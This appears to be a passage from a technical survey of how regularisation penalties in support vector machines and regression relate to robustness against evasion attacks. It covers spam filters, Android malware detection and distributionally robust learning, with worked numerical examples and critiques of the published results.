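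The bound is weak as a practical guarantee. With two features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, there are 9 boxes for each label. By Xu and colleagues' formula, the learner needs more than 10,000 training messages before the bound guarantees even a small probability that fewer than a tenth of the messages have no partner. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. The article's abstract presents robustness as the reason why regularised support vector machines generalise well, which goes further than the proof. Robustness is one sufficient explanation among several, because Ingo Steinwart had already proved the same convergence by other means in 2005.

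The theorem also helps the learner choose c. If the total change is uncertain but has a known distribution, the learner can pick a c that the total will exceed only rarely, which makes the penalised training loss an upper bound on the true loss with high probability. A learner who prefers to minimise the expected worst-case loss can use the average of c, because the right-hand side of the theorem is linear in c. If the budget is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the coefficient should be 0.5. Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting the training data in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other to estimate the size and direction of the changes. Because this estimate relies on past mail, it may miss changes that a spammer makes later.

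### When the data are separable

Text data can easily violate the non-separability condition. Filters often have far more features than training messages, as those of Brückner and colleagues did, and some linear classifier will then usually fit every training label.

If the data are separable, the formula can fail at some w and b but not at others. It still holds wherever at least one message is misclassified or has a score no further than 1 on the correct side, since such a message is already at the start of the hinge's slope or on it. If every message lies beyond the margin, the attacker first has to close the smallest of the gaps. Call that gap s. The worst total loss is then

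max(0, c‖w‖\* − s).

For the blocked message (1, 1) alone, s is 1 and the result is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, whereas the penalty formula gives 2.5. The formula is still an upper bound on the damage.

The two training problems can then have different solutions. Take a single feature, one spam message at x = 1, one legitimate message at x = −1, a shared budget of 0.5 and b = 0. With w = 1, both messages lie exactly at the margin, and the worst-case loss and the penalised loss are both 0.5. With w = 2, the scores are 2 and −2, and moving one message by 0.5 brings its score only to the margin. The worst-case loss is now 0, but the penalised loss is 1. The larger weight is therefore better under the worst-case loss but worse under the penalised loss. Both filters still classify every message the same way, because their boundary is at x = 0, but with less symmetrical data the boundaries could differ as well.

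### Attackers who can only add words

The theorem requires that the attacker can raise a message's score by exactly as much as it can lower it, and that the same set of changes is available for every message. Sets defined by a limit on a norm satisfy this, as do ellipsoids centred on zero. If the attacker could change scores more in one direction than the other, the added loss would depend on whether the misclassified messages were spam or legitimate.

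An attacker who can only add words is a simple example. Both "free" and "winner" count towards spam, so with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 this attacker can raise a score by 2.5 but cannot lower it. Only legitimate mail would be at risk of misclassification, not the spam messages in the table. The theorem also does not cover the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model, who edits spam but not legitimate mail.

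Word frequencies cause a similar problem because they cannot be negative, but the worst attack in the example changes the delivered message from (1, 0) to (0.7, −0.4). If the attacker has to keep every frequency at zero or above, the worst total is 4.5 instead of 5.5. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) describes sets of changes for data that are always positive. In a test on wine measurements, its support vector machine used a set of possible values for each wine instead of a penalty, and the effect was similar to that of an ordinary penalty. Only similarity can be expected here, because neither the budgets nor the sets meet the conditions for equality.

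The symmetric sets still leave a good deal of choice. The penalty is the largest value of w·δ over all permitted changes δ to a single message. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken under varying background light, where each pixel can change a lot but all pixels change together. In the extreme case where all d pixels change by exactly the same amount and the Euclidean length of the change is at most c, the penalty is c|Σⱼ wⱼ|/√d. This is zero for any classifier whose weights add up to zero, however large they are, because a uniform change in brightness does not affect its output. A penalty on the length of w would shrink those weights for no benefit. Later researchers designed penalties for particular attackers in the same way.

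### Kernels and the counterexample of 2013

The proof also assumes that a given change has the same effect on the score wherever the message starts, which is true only if the score is linear. Kernel methods produce curved boundaries by mapping each message x to a much longer, possibly infinite, list of numbers Φ(x) and training a linear classifier on these lists. The learner never has to write the lists out, because a kernel function k(x, x′) gives the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′) directly. Here, the feature space contains the lists Φ(x), and the input space contains the original messages.

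The same proof works if the attacker alters the lists Φ(xᵢ) under a shared budget, provided no linear classifier in the feature space separates them. The worst total loss is Σᵢ hᵢ + c‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w in the feature space. A kernel support vector machine is therefore robust to changes in the feature space, but spammers write their messages in the input space.

The non-separability condition also fails with the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical messages and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the training messages are all different, the matrix of their kernel values is invertible. The learner can then find weights that give each message any desired score, and so put them all on the correct side. Because this makes the data separable in the feature space, Xu and colleagues claim only an upper bound for this kernel.

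Another upper bound relates changes in the input space to changes in the feature space. For a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, a change of Euclidean length 0.5 in the input space moves Φ(x) by √(2 − 2e^(−0.25)), or about 0.67. A classifier that can withstand every change of length 0.67 in the feature space can therefore withstand every change of length 0.5 to the message. Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this for continuous kernels on bounded data. The result's usefulness depends on how smooth the kernel is. Their example is a kernel that equals 1 if two messages are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, even the smallest edit moves Φ(x) by √2, and the trained classifier assigns the same label to every message outside its training set.

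In an appendix, Xu and colleagues claimed that, for kernels that depend only on distance, an attacker with an input budget can push the score exactly as far as one with the matching budget in the feature space. Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013) refuted this with a two-page counterexample in *Comment on "robustness and regularization of support vector machines"*. They took the Gaussian kernel and set w = Φ(x) for some message x. Leaving out the constant b, an altered message x + δ has the score k(x, x + δ), which is 1 if δ = 0 and less than 1 otherwise. But in the feature space, an attacker with the budget of 0.67 can move along w and raise the score to 1.67.

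The mistake was to assume that for every point in the feature space, some message has an image Φ(x′) arbitrarily close to it. Under the Gaussian kernel, every image has length 1, so no image lies near a point at distance 1.67 from the origin. The rest of the article does not use the refuted theorem, as Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi point out, and the main results are unaffected.

The gap also matters for evasion. In the same example, an attacker who edits the message by 0.5 can lower the score from 1 to about 0.78, while the attacker in the feature space can lower it to about 0.33. A learner who guards against the second attacker is preparing for a drop about three times as large as the first can cause.

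The feature-space attacker remains popular because its best move has a formula. The worst change to an actual message generally does not, since with a nonlinear kernel the attacker's problem is no longer convex. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, apply the feature-space approach to regression with a per-sample budget δ. The worst squared error for a prediction f(x) is

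(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

The per-sample budget places the norm inside the loss, as with the hinge loss. If the prediction error is 3 and δ‖f‖ is 2.5, the loss adds them before squaring, which gives 5.5² = 30.25, whereas an ordinary penalty would square each first and give 3² + 2.5² = 15.25. The problem is convex, and Ribeiro and colleagues solve it by repeatedly running ordinary penalised regression, updating the weights on the training examples each time.

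Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, criticise Xu and colleagues for reporting no experiments on whether kernel support vector machines resist attacks on real inputs. Yadav and colleagues found that kernel image classifiers were consistently more accurate under attack than neural networks when both were trained in the ordinary way, in some cases by 40 percentage points. Because this compares different types of model, it cannot show how much of the difference comes from the regularisation penalty. The paper also cites an earlier study that found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and stresses that the Gaussian kernel needs proper tuning.

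### A budget without a motive

The attacker in the theorem has a budget but no aims of its own. In the two-message example, it uses the whole budget on the message that the filter already delivers. A spammer would gain nothing from that and would instead edit the blocked message, stopping as soon as it got through. If the worst-classified message were legitimate, the theorem's attacker would use the budget to make it look even more like spam to the filter. This attacker also incurs no penalty for edits within the budget, unlike the attackers in the Nash and Stackelberg games.

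Xu and colleagues mention spammers as one of several reasons to prepare for altered data, alongside noisy measurements and slightly shifted images, but they did not set out to model an attacker with motives. Whatever such an attacker wants, it cannot cause more than the worst-case loss as long as it stays within the budget, so the penalised training loss is still an upper bound on the loss it can cause.

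The bound may be far above the loss a real attacker would cause, and minimising it does not necessarily produce the best filter. The ordinary support vector machine that did worse than the Nash filters on later mail already had a penalty on its weights.

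## Choosing the penalty from the attacker's budget, 2011–2020

The theorem of Xu and colleagues also allows a learner to start from the edits an attacker is likely to make and choose the penalty that guards against them. During the 2010s, researchers chose penalties this way for spam filters and malware detectors. Others found games in which the attacker has its own aims but the learner can still train a known type of support vector machine or a penalised regression, though sometimes only as an approximation.

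### An attacker who lowers every score equally

In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer derived two such reductions from their Stackelberg game by changing the attacker's loss. In the first, the loss is simply the score, so the attacker wants a lower score however low it already is. The slope of this loss is 1 at every score, so 1 replaces σ in the earlier equation for the attacker's best response. If aᵢ is the importance of message i to the attacker and ρ sets the cost of editing, the altered message is

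xᵢ′ = xᵢ − (n aᵢ/ρ) w.

The score of message i therefore falls by n aᵢ‖w‖²/ρ. If all n messages matter equally, aᵢ is 1/n and every score falls by the same amount, κ = ‖w‖²/ρ. For the two-word filter with w = (3, 4) and ρ = 50, κ is 25/50 = 0.5, and the attacker changes each message by (−0.06, −0.08).

The learner can put this drop straight into the hinge loss. A message with an original score of s has a loss of

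max(0, 1 + κ − s) if it is spam, and max(0, 1 − κ + s) if it is legitimate.

With κ = 0.5, a spam message has no loss if its score is at least 1.5, and a legitimate one has no loss if its score is at most −0.5. This is a support vector machine with uneven margins, which Li and Shawe-Taylor introduced in 2003 for classifying Chinese documents. As editing becomes harder, κ shrinks towards 0 and the two margins become equal.

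Brückner and Scheffer's score has no separate constant. If the learner may also choose a constant b without penalty, the game simplifies further to training an ordinary support vector machine. Every score enters the loss as w·xᵢ + b − κ, so the learner can treat b − κ as one constant. The weights are the same as without an attacker, and only b changes, increasing by κ. For example, if κ = 0.5 and ordinary training gives w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the game gives the same weights and b = −4.5.

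In this case, the learner just makes the filter stricter by the amount that senders will lower their scores. This works as long as honest senders edit their mail too. An unedited honest message that scores −0.3 under the ordinary filter scores 0.2 under the stricter one, which blocks it. If the attacker cares more about some messages than others, the scores drop by different amounts, and no single constant can offset them.

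### An attacker with exactly the opposite loss

In the second reduction, the attacker's loss is the negative of the learner's and both players give each message the same weight cᵢ. The attacker can treat each message separately and solves

max over xᵢ′ of cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) − (ρ/2n) ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²,

where ℓ is the learner's loss. Brückner and Scheffer then replace the cost of editing with a fixed limit on the size of each edit. The learner's problem becomes

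min over w of Σᵢ cᵢ max over permitted xᵢ′ of ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

With the hinge loss, this formulation is Teo and colleagues' support vector machine for invariances. If the limit is a Euclidean distance, it is also robust optimisation with a per-sample budget.

Brückner and Scheffer treat the limit and the cost as equivalent, but the limit that matches a given cost depends on the filter. With the hinge loss, equal weights and ρ = 50, an attacker who finds an edit worthwhile moves the message by ‖w‖/ρ, which is 0.1 for a filter with w = (3, 4). If the learner doubles w, the attacker moves the message by 0.2. A learner who trains against a fixed limit of 0.1 therefore ignores that a larger w leads to larger edits.

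A limit such as the K in Globerson and Roweis's deletion filter is at least easier to interpret than ρ, whose meaning becomes clear only once someone counts the resulting edits. In Brückner and Scheffer's tests with a logistic attacker, the average spam message changed by about 32 words at ρ = 4, 16 words at ρ = 64 and fewer than 2 at ρ = 1,024.

### Few large edits or many small ones

The equivalence theorem pairs each norm used to measure the attacker's edits with a penalty, the dual norm. Two filters can illustrate why the pairing matters. Both have weights with a Euclidean length of 1, but one gives 100 words a weight of 0.1 each, while the other gives a single word a weight of 1.

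| What the attacker's budget limits | Matching penalty | Drop in score, 100 weights of 0.1 | Drop in score, one weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change over all features, at most 1 | Largest weight | 0.1 | 1 |
| Euclidean length of the change, at most 1 | Length of w | 1 | 1 |
| Change to each feature, at most 0.1 | Sum of the weights | 1 | 0.1 |

An attacker who can make only a limited total change puts all of it into the word with the largest weight in absolute value, so the learner should keep that weight small. Penalising the largest absolute weight tends to make the weights equal in size, because the others can grow to match it without increasing the penalty. An attacker who can make a small change to every feature benefits from each weight, so the learner should keep the sum of the absolute weights small. A penalty on this sum grows at the same rate with the size of every weight,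 and sets a weight to exactly zero if it doesn't reduce the loss enough to offset the penalty. The resulting classifier is sparse, meaning most of its weights are zero.

Security researchers had already recommended even weights for spam filters, on the intuition that a spammer would then have to change more words. The theorem gave a reason for this advice but also showed that even weights are the wrong choice against many small edits.

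The penalty matches the attack less closely when features can only be present or absent. An attacker who switches K features lowers the score by at most the sum of the K largest weights, while the penalty is K times the largest weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 1 and two switches, the score drops by at most 7, but the penalty is 8. The theorem also requires the shared budget and symmetric edits, and many attackers meet neither condition.

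Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), gives a reason besides computing time for choosing a penalty over a game. The proof that the game has a unique equilibrium requires the attacker's objective to be twice differentiable, but the total absolute change in the features is not differentiable where any feature is unchanged. The proof therefore does not cover attackers who edit only a few features, although they are the most natural model of a spammer.

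Torkamani and Lowd extended the method to structured prediction in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines* (2014). A structured predictor chooses many related labels together, such as one for every page in a network of linked websites. They showed that robustness to bounded changes in the feature space again amounts to adding a penalty. For ellipsoidal limits, the penalty comes from the dual norm, as in ordinary classification. For limits given by a list of linear inequalities, the penalty is linear in a transformed version of the weights. The learner can combine the two kinds of limit, which helps when the attacker's options do not fit a single norm.

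### Tests on spam and infected PDF files

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) compared support vector machines that differed only in their penalty. Their spam data, from the TREC 2007 collection, had 200 features, each recording whether a word was present, and the attacker could add or remove words. The other data set had about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious PDF files, described by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. Removing a keyword can break a malicious file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Each of five runs used 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples, half for training and half for testing.

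In both applications the attacker knew the classifier and changed as few features as possible. Detection fell most slowly for the machine that penalised the largest weight, as the matching rule predicts. The standard machine, which penalises the length of the weight vector w, was clearly less secure.

Even weights have a practical drawback, because the classifier has to extract and store every feature. This matters on phones and other small devices. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed an octagonal penalty, which mixes the two extremes:

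(1 − t) Σⱼ|wⱼ| + t maxⱼ|wⱼ|, with t between 0 and 1.

For w = (3, 4) and t = 0.5, the octagonal penalty is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5. Its name comes from the octagon formed by weights with the same penalty when there are two features. Raising t makes the classifier more secure against a few large edits but less sparse. In the tests, the octagonal machine was reasonably secure with far fewer nonzero weights than the machine that penalised only the largest weight.

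The PDF results also revealed a weakness in the evenness index, which divides the average absolute weight by the largest, giving 3.5/4 = 0.875 for w = (3, 4). On the PDF data, the octagonal machine had less even weights than the standard one but was more secure. The index counts all weights, but an attacker who can only add keywords benefits only from the negative ones, so an index for that attacker would have to leave out the positive weights.

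The other half of the matching rule has much less support. Demontis and colleagues also attacked images of handwritten digits, where the standard machine and one with a mixed penalty resisted many small changes better than the machine with even weights. But they limited the Euclidean length of the attacker's change, so this test does not show that a penalty on the sum of the weights is best when every pixel has its own limit. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) studied that kind of limit in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* and found that sparsity helped, but they used a filter to make the input images sparse before classification instead of relying on a penalty on the weights.

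### Kernel machines and empty regions

For classifiers with curved boundaries, the choice of penalty is only part of the defence. Russu and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, found that the kernel function was also crucial. Changing the kernel's parameters and weighting the two kinds of classification error differently could improve security further. On spam and PDF malware, these changes produced boundaries that enclosed the legitimate data more tightly, and training took no more computation than for an ordinary kernel machine.

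The Gaussian kernel illustrates the reason for enclosing the legitimate data. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples, plus a constant b. If an input is far from every example, all the similarities are close to 0 and the score is close to b. If b is negative, the classifier accepts such inputs as legitimate, so a malware author can escape detection by making a file unlike known malware, without making it look like a legitimate file. If the boundary encloses the legitimate data, the author has to imitate a legitimate file, which is often much harder.

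Russu uses this distinction to separate two kinds of weakness. If an attack succeeds in an empty region, the learning algorithm is at fault, and different training could remove the weakness. If an attack succeeds because the altered malware has the same features as a legitimate file, no boundary could separate the two, and the learner needs better features.

### Capped weights for Android malware

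Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tested the method on a much larger scale with Drebin, a malware detector that runs on Android phones. Drebin inspects an app without running it and records which of more than a million possible features are present, including permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions. A linear support vector machine then classifies the app.

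The new version keeps the usual hinge loss and the penalty on the squared length of w, but adds a lower and an upper limit for each weight. This has much the same effect as a penalty on the largest weight, and the limits can also vary with how easy each feature is to change. The only extra operation in training is to reset any weight outside its limits to the nearest permitted value after each step.

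Demontis and colleagues chose the limits by testing several pairs on held-out data. They scored each pair mainly on detection without an attack, giving a small weight to detection under simulated attacks. The study used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the classifiers on 30,000 apps, described by the 10,000 most informative features, and set each classifier's threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless apps.

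The strongest attacker knew every weight, a setting that Biggio and Roli recommend for measuring the worst damage an attack could do. This attacker ranked the features by the size of their weights and changed them in that order, skipping any change that would raise the score. It could add any feature but remove only those in the program code, because removing an entry from the app's manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components) would break the app.

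Detection by the original Drebin fell to 60 percent after two features were changed, while the version with capped weights fell to that level only after fifteen. That is 7.5 times as many changes, although the paper puts the improvement at about ten times. The size of the largest weights explains most of the difference. One change could lower the original classifier's score by about 2.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the capped version and about 1 for an earlier defence that averaged many classifiers trained on random subsets of the features.

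Performance without an attack suffered little. The averaged classifier detected just over 96 percent of malware, and the other two did slightly worse. A version of the capped classifier that used only manifest features, which attackers cannot remove, did significantly worse, although it looked like the safer design.

The caps also affected which features the attacker changed. The best attack on the original Drebin mostly added features that are rare in malware, such as a permission that appears in 0.05 percent of malicious apps. Adding a permission is easy and does not affect how the app works. The best attack on the capped version, whose weights were nearly equal, mostly removed features that are common in malware, such as a call that returns the name of the phone network. Removing a call usually means hiding it in encrypted code, and a mistake can stop the app from running. The count of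 fifteen may therefore understate how hard the capped version is to evade.

The researchers also tried attackers with less information. One trained its own copy of the classifier on other data, and the caps helped about as clearly against it. Another changed the features that differed most in frequency between malicious and harmless apps, without imitating the classifier. Each change was less effective, but after many changes the malware had almost the same features as harmless apps, a weakness that no penalty can repair.

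### One attacker and several learners

Malware authors seldom write a separate program for each organisation they attack. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game in which N learners each train a linear regression, and one attacker sees all the models and sends the same altered inputs to every learner. The attacker wants every prediction to be near a target z, such as a low maliciousness score, and incurs a penalty of ρ times the squared size of the change. The attacker supplies a share β of the inputs.

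The attacker's best response has an exact formula, but it contains the inverse of a matrix that depends on every learner's weights. Substituting it into the learners' costs makes them too complicated to minimise directly. Tong and colleagues therefore replaced each cost with a simpler upper bound. In the game with these new costs, there is exactly one equilibrium, and all learners choose the same weights. Each can find them alone by solving

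min over w of ‖Xw − y‖² + (β(N + 1)/2ρ²) ‖z − y‖² ‖w‖⁴,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y holds the correct values. The penalty grows with the fourth power of the length of w, so doubling the weights makes it 16 times as large, compared with 4 times for the usual squared length. It also grows with the number of learners. With five learners, the coefficient is three times what it would be with one, because an edit that can fool five victims is worth more to the attacker.

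This solves the simplified game exactly, but the simplified game may be far from the original. The upper bound includes a constant of unknown size, which Tong and colleagues drop because it does not affect the best weights. They also claim the penalised problem is equivalent to a robust regression, but their proof leaves out a cross term. If a prediction is already wrong by 1 and the attacker moves it by another 1 in the same direction, the squared error is (1 + 1)² = 4, but the formula in the proof gives 1² + 1² = 2. The set of changes allowed to the attacker also depends on the weights, whereas robust optimisation fixes it in advance. The penalty is better understood as a plausible approximation, to be judged by the experiments.

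Those experiments had five learners and used wine ratings, Boston house prices and maliciousness scores for PDF files. On the wine data, the attacker tried to raise each rating by five standard deviations, up to the maximum of 10. When the learners knew the attacker's parameters, the new method had clearly smaller errors under attack than ordinary least squares, the lasso or ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of w. Without an attack, the lasso did better on the PDF data. The new method largely kept its advantage when the learners' estimates of the parameters were wrong, and overestimating the attacker did less harm than underestimating it.

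On the house prices, lasso and ridge regression did worse than regression with no penalty when most of the data came from the attacker, so a penalty does not always help against an attack. Tong and colleagues suggest that the penalties, whose strength had been set by cross-validation on clean data, were too weak for the attack. All the attacks in these tests followed the model's own formula for the attacker's best response, so the tests give little evidence about attackers with other aims.

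### Edits to working apps

In most of these experiments, the attacker changed a list of numbers, and nobody checked that a working program or a readable email could produce the new list. Security researchers call this a feature-space attack, and an attack that alters the program itself a problem-space attack. Demontis and colleagues' Android study included one problem-space test, in which they disguised about 1,500 malicious apps in seven ways with DexGuard, a commercial tool that protects software from copying. Every classifier still detected at least 90 percent of the apps, but the test was mild because DexGuard leaves the manifest mostly intact and was not designed to evade Drebin.

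Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, compared feature-space attacks with attacks on real apps on three Android malware detectors, including Drebin and a neural network version of it. One of their attacks replaced a suspicious call, such as the one that sends a text message, with an encoded version and added code to decode it when the app runs. The researchers retrained each detector on malware altered by one kind of attack or the other. Retraining on feature-space attacks gave little or no protection against the altered apps, and sometimes made detection worse. The gap between the two kinds of retraining reached 96 percent. Retraining on one attack that altered real apps often helped against other such attacks.

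Berger and colleagues tested retraining, so their results do not directly measure how well weight penalties work. But both defences rely on an assumption about which feature changes are possible, and that assumption failed. Hiding one function call can remove one feature and add several others, while some features cannot be changed without breaking the app. An attack within a budget of fifteen features may therefore take a few minutes or be impossible.

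A learner could reduce this problem by making real edits to working apps and recording which features change together and which never do. The capped version of Drebin has a separate limit for each weight, so the learner could use these records to set tight limits for features that attackers can change easily and loose ones for the rest. Demontis and colleagues gave all 10,000 features the same two limits in their experiments.

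## Extending the equivalence to regression, shifted distributions and unrestricted classifiers

The support vector machine theorem concerns a linear classifier, the hinge loss and an attacker with a shared budget. Researchers have since worked out what changes when the learner predicts a number instead of a class, when the attacker shifts a whole distribution of inputs, and when the classifier is unrestricted. In some cases the penalty equals the damage under weaker conditions than the original theorem requires, and in others it only bounds or approximates the damage.

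### Regression with one budget for all the data

Let e = y − Xw be the list of errors that a linear regression makes on n training examples. The attacker alters the inputs in X, which changes the predictions. Bertsimas and Copenhaver asked when the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty that depends only on w.

It does if the attacker's budget measures the shifts in the same way as the loss measures the errors. Suppose the loss is the length ‖e‖, the square root of the sum of squared errors, and the attacker can shift the predictions by any list of amounts whose length is at most c·h(w), where h is a norm. The new errors cannot be longer than ‖e‖ + c·h(w). The attacker reaches this limit by shifting each prediction in proportion to its error, which stretches e without changing its direction. The worst case is therefore exactly

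‖e‖ + c·h(w).

As in the earlier results, a budget for the total size of all changes to X makes h(w) the length of w, and a separate budget for each feature gives the lasso. An attacker who can combine both kinds of change gives the elastic net, a standard method that uses both penalties. None of these results needs a condition like non-separability, because the length of e has no flat part where the attacker would waste effort.

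The equivalence fails when the attacker has a separate budget for each sample. If two samples have errors of 3 and 4 and the attacker can shift each prediction by 1, the length of the error vector e rises from 5 to √(4² + 5²) ≈ 6.40. If the errors are 5 and 0, the length rises from 5 to only √(6² + 1²) ≈ 6.08. The weights and the original loss could be the same in both cases, so no penalty that depends only on w can give both results. The penalty formula gives 5 + √2 ≈ 6.41 in both cases, which is an upper bound.

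For n examples and a per-sample budget of ε, the length of e under attack lies between ‖e‖ + ε‖w‖\* and ‖e‖ + √n·ε‖w‖\*. With 10,000 examples, the penalty in the upper bound is 100 times the one in the lower bound. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also constructed examples in which the robust weights do not solve the penalised problem, however the strength of the penalty is tuned.

The sum of absolute errors has the same slope everywhere, so shifting each prediction away from its target by ε‖w‖\* always adds nε‖w‖\* to the total. In the example, the sum rises by 2 in both cases. A plain penalty is therefore exact for this loss even with per-sample budgets, whereas it is never exact for the hinge loss when some examples lie safely beyond the margin.

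### Squared errors, ridge regression and the lasso

Most regressions minimise the average squared error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, studied this loss with a per-sample budget. As in their later kernel method, the worst loss on one example is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)². Writing a for ε‖w‖\* and averaging over the examples gives

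average of e² + 2a × (average of |e|) + a².

The last term is an ordinary penalty on the squared norm of w. The middle term also grows with the weights, but it penalises the same weights more heavily when the model's errors are larger.

The middle term simplifies when all targets are positive, every feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. The average absolute error then equals the average target, whatever the weights are, so the learner is solving a standard penalised regression. If the attacker can change each feature by up to ε, this regression is the lasso with some penalty strength, although no formula converts ε into that strength. If the attacker has a Euclidean budget, it is ridge regression.

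The similarity extends beyond these conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues varied the attacker's budget and plotted the resulting weights, using records of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each. For an attacker who can change every feature, the curves were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. For a Euclidean budget, they resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget made all the weights exactly zero, whereas ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero.

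The middle term also adjusts the penalty to the noise in the targets. A good penalty strength for the lasso depends on the noise level, which the learner seldom knows. In the robust version, noisier targets produce larger errors, which automatically strengthen the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for a budget set independently of the noise level. The square-root lasso, which uses the root of the average squared error as its loss, has the same property.

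Training against per-sample attacks no longer requires an inner search, but general-purpose solvers can still be slow. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, therefore designed faster ones. Their method for regression uses the identity

(|e| + a)² = min over η between 0 and 1 of e²/η + a²/(1 − η).

When the η values, one per example, are fixed, the learner's problem is a weighted ridge regression. The solver alternates between solving this regression and updating η with a simple formula. On the genomes of 504 wheat lines, it finished in under five minutes, while a general-purpose solver had not converged after a day. With the default budget, the model explained 35 percent of the variance in a plant trait, compared with 38 percent for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

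For classification with the logistic loss, the solver treats the norm of w as a separate variable, which makes the objective smooth. The remaining error after k steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/k, or 1/k² with a standard acceleration. For a method borrowed from deep learning, the guarantee is only 1/√k. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many steps with acceleration, but 10,000 times as many under the weaker guarantee.

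In their 2025 work on kernels, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a learner can again choose the budget without knowing the noise level, and they extended the method to combinations of several kernels. These default budgets suit learners who want accurate predictions on clean data. They shrink as the training set grows, even though a spammer can still edit messages just as much, so a learner who expects evasion still has to estimate the budget from what the attacker can do.

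### Moving a distribution

Another line of work lets the attacker change the data distribution. The minimax probability machine of Lanckriet and colleagues did this in 2002, but its attacker had to preserve the mean and covariance of each class. In newer work, the attacker can choose any distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data.

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving probability mass, where moving a share m of the mass over a distance d takes m × d work. In a training set of n messages, each message has a share of 1/n, so moving one message by d takes d/n work. If the attacker is limited to a Wasserstein distance of ε, the changes to all messages can total at most nε. The limit therefore applies to the average change per message, and the attacker can divide the total among messages unevenly.

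In the earlier two-message example, the shared budget of 0.5 corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of 0.25, and the worst average loss is 2.75, half the worst total of 5.5.

The distributional attacker has one additional power, because it can split a message and move only part of its mass. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, showed that this removes the non-separability condition. If the attacker can move inputs anywhere but cannot change labels, the worst average loss of a linear classifier is exactly

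average loss + ε × (steepest slope of the loss) × ‖w‖\*.

The steepest slope is 1 for both the hinge loss and the logistic loss.

The earlier separable example, with a spam message at x = 1, w = 2 and a shared budget of 0.5, shows how splitting helps. An attacker who moves whole messages causes no loss there, although the penalty formula gives a total of 1. If the attacker instead moves a tenth of the message ten times as far, by 5, that part's score falls from 2 to −8 and its loss rises to 9, adding 0.9 to the total. Moving a hundredth of the message by 50 adds 0.99. The total approaches 1 as the part shrinks, so the formula is exact in the limit. Splitting also makes the formula exact for the logistic loss, whose slope approaches 1 only for badly misclassified inputs.

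The equivalence is exact only for an implausible attacker, who makes a tiny share of messages absurdly extreme. Word frequencies and pixel brightness have limits. If the learner includes these limits in the model, the simple penalty becomes an upper bound. For the hinge loss, the exact problem is still convex, but it has extra variables for every training message.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues objected more to the fixed labels. They argue that a standard penalty implicitly assumes that every training label is correct, which is untenable in most applications, and they let the attacker flip labels but penalise each flip. Fixed labels are reasonable for evasion, since a disguised spam message is still spam. Flipped labels better model mistakes by the people who label the mail.

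#### Squared loss and the choice of distance

For squared errors, an attacker with an average budget could cause unlimited loss by moving a small share of the mass very far. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, therefore made the cost grow with the square of the distance. The budget ε now limits the root of the average squared change, known as a Wasserstein distance of order 2. With fixed targets, the worst average squared error is exactly

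(√(average squared error) + ε‖w‖\*)².

If the attacker can change every feature, minimising this expression is the same as training the square-root lasso. For errors of 3 and 4 and ε‖w‖\* = 1, the expression gives about 20.57, compared with 20.5 for an attacker who can shift each prediction by at most 1. For errors of 5 and 0, the expression still gives about 20.57, but the per-sample attacker reaches 18.5. An attacker with a shared budget can concentrate on the example with the larger error.

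The distributional view also offers ways to set the budget when the only concern is that the training set is a limited sample. One is to choose ε so that the true distribution probably lies within that distance of the training data. With many features, the distance needed shrinks very slowly as data is added. By the rate that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite, halving it with ten features takes about 2,000 times as much data. Blanchet and colleagues instead chose the smallest distance at which the true weights are a plausible solution with, for example, 95 percent confidence. This distance halves when the training set is four times as large. In their tests, models trained with it predicted about as well as those with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, without repeated training. Like the default budgets for regression, it allows only for sampling error.

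### Smooth losses and small budgets

The exact formulas rely on linear predictions. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, derived an approximation for other models. A small change to an input raises the loss by at most about the size of the change times the dual norm of the loss's gradient at that input. The gradient here describes how the loss responds to the input, whereas training normally uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The approximate worst case is

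average loss + ε × (a summary of the gradient norms at the training inputs).

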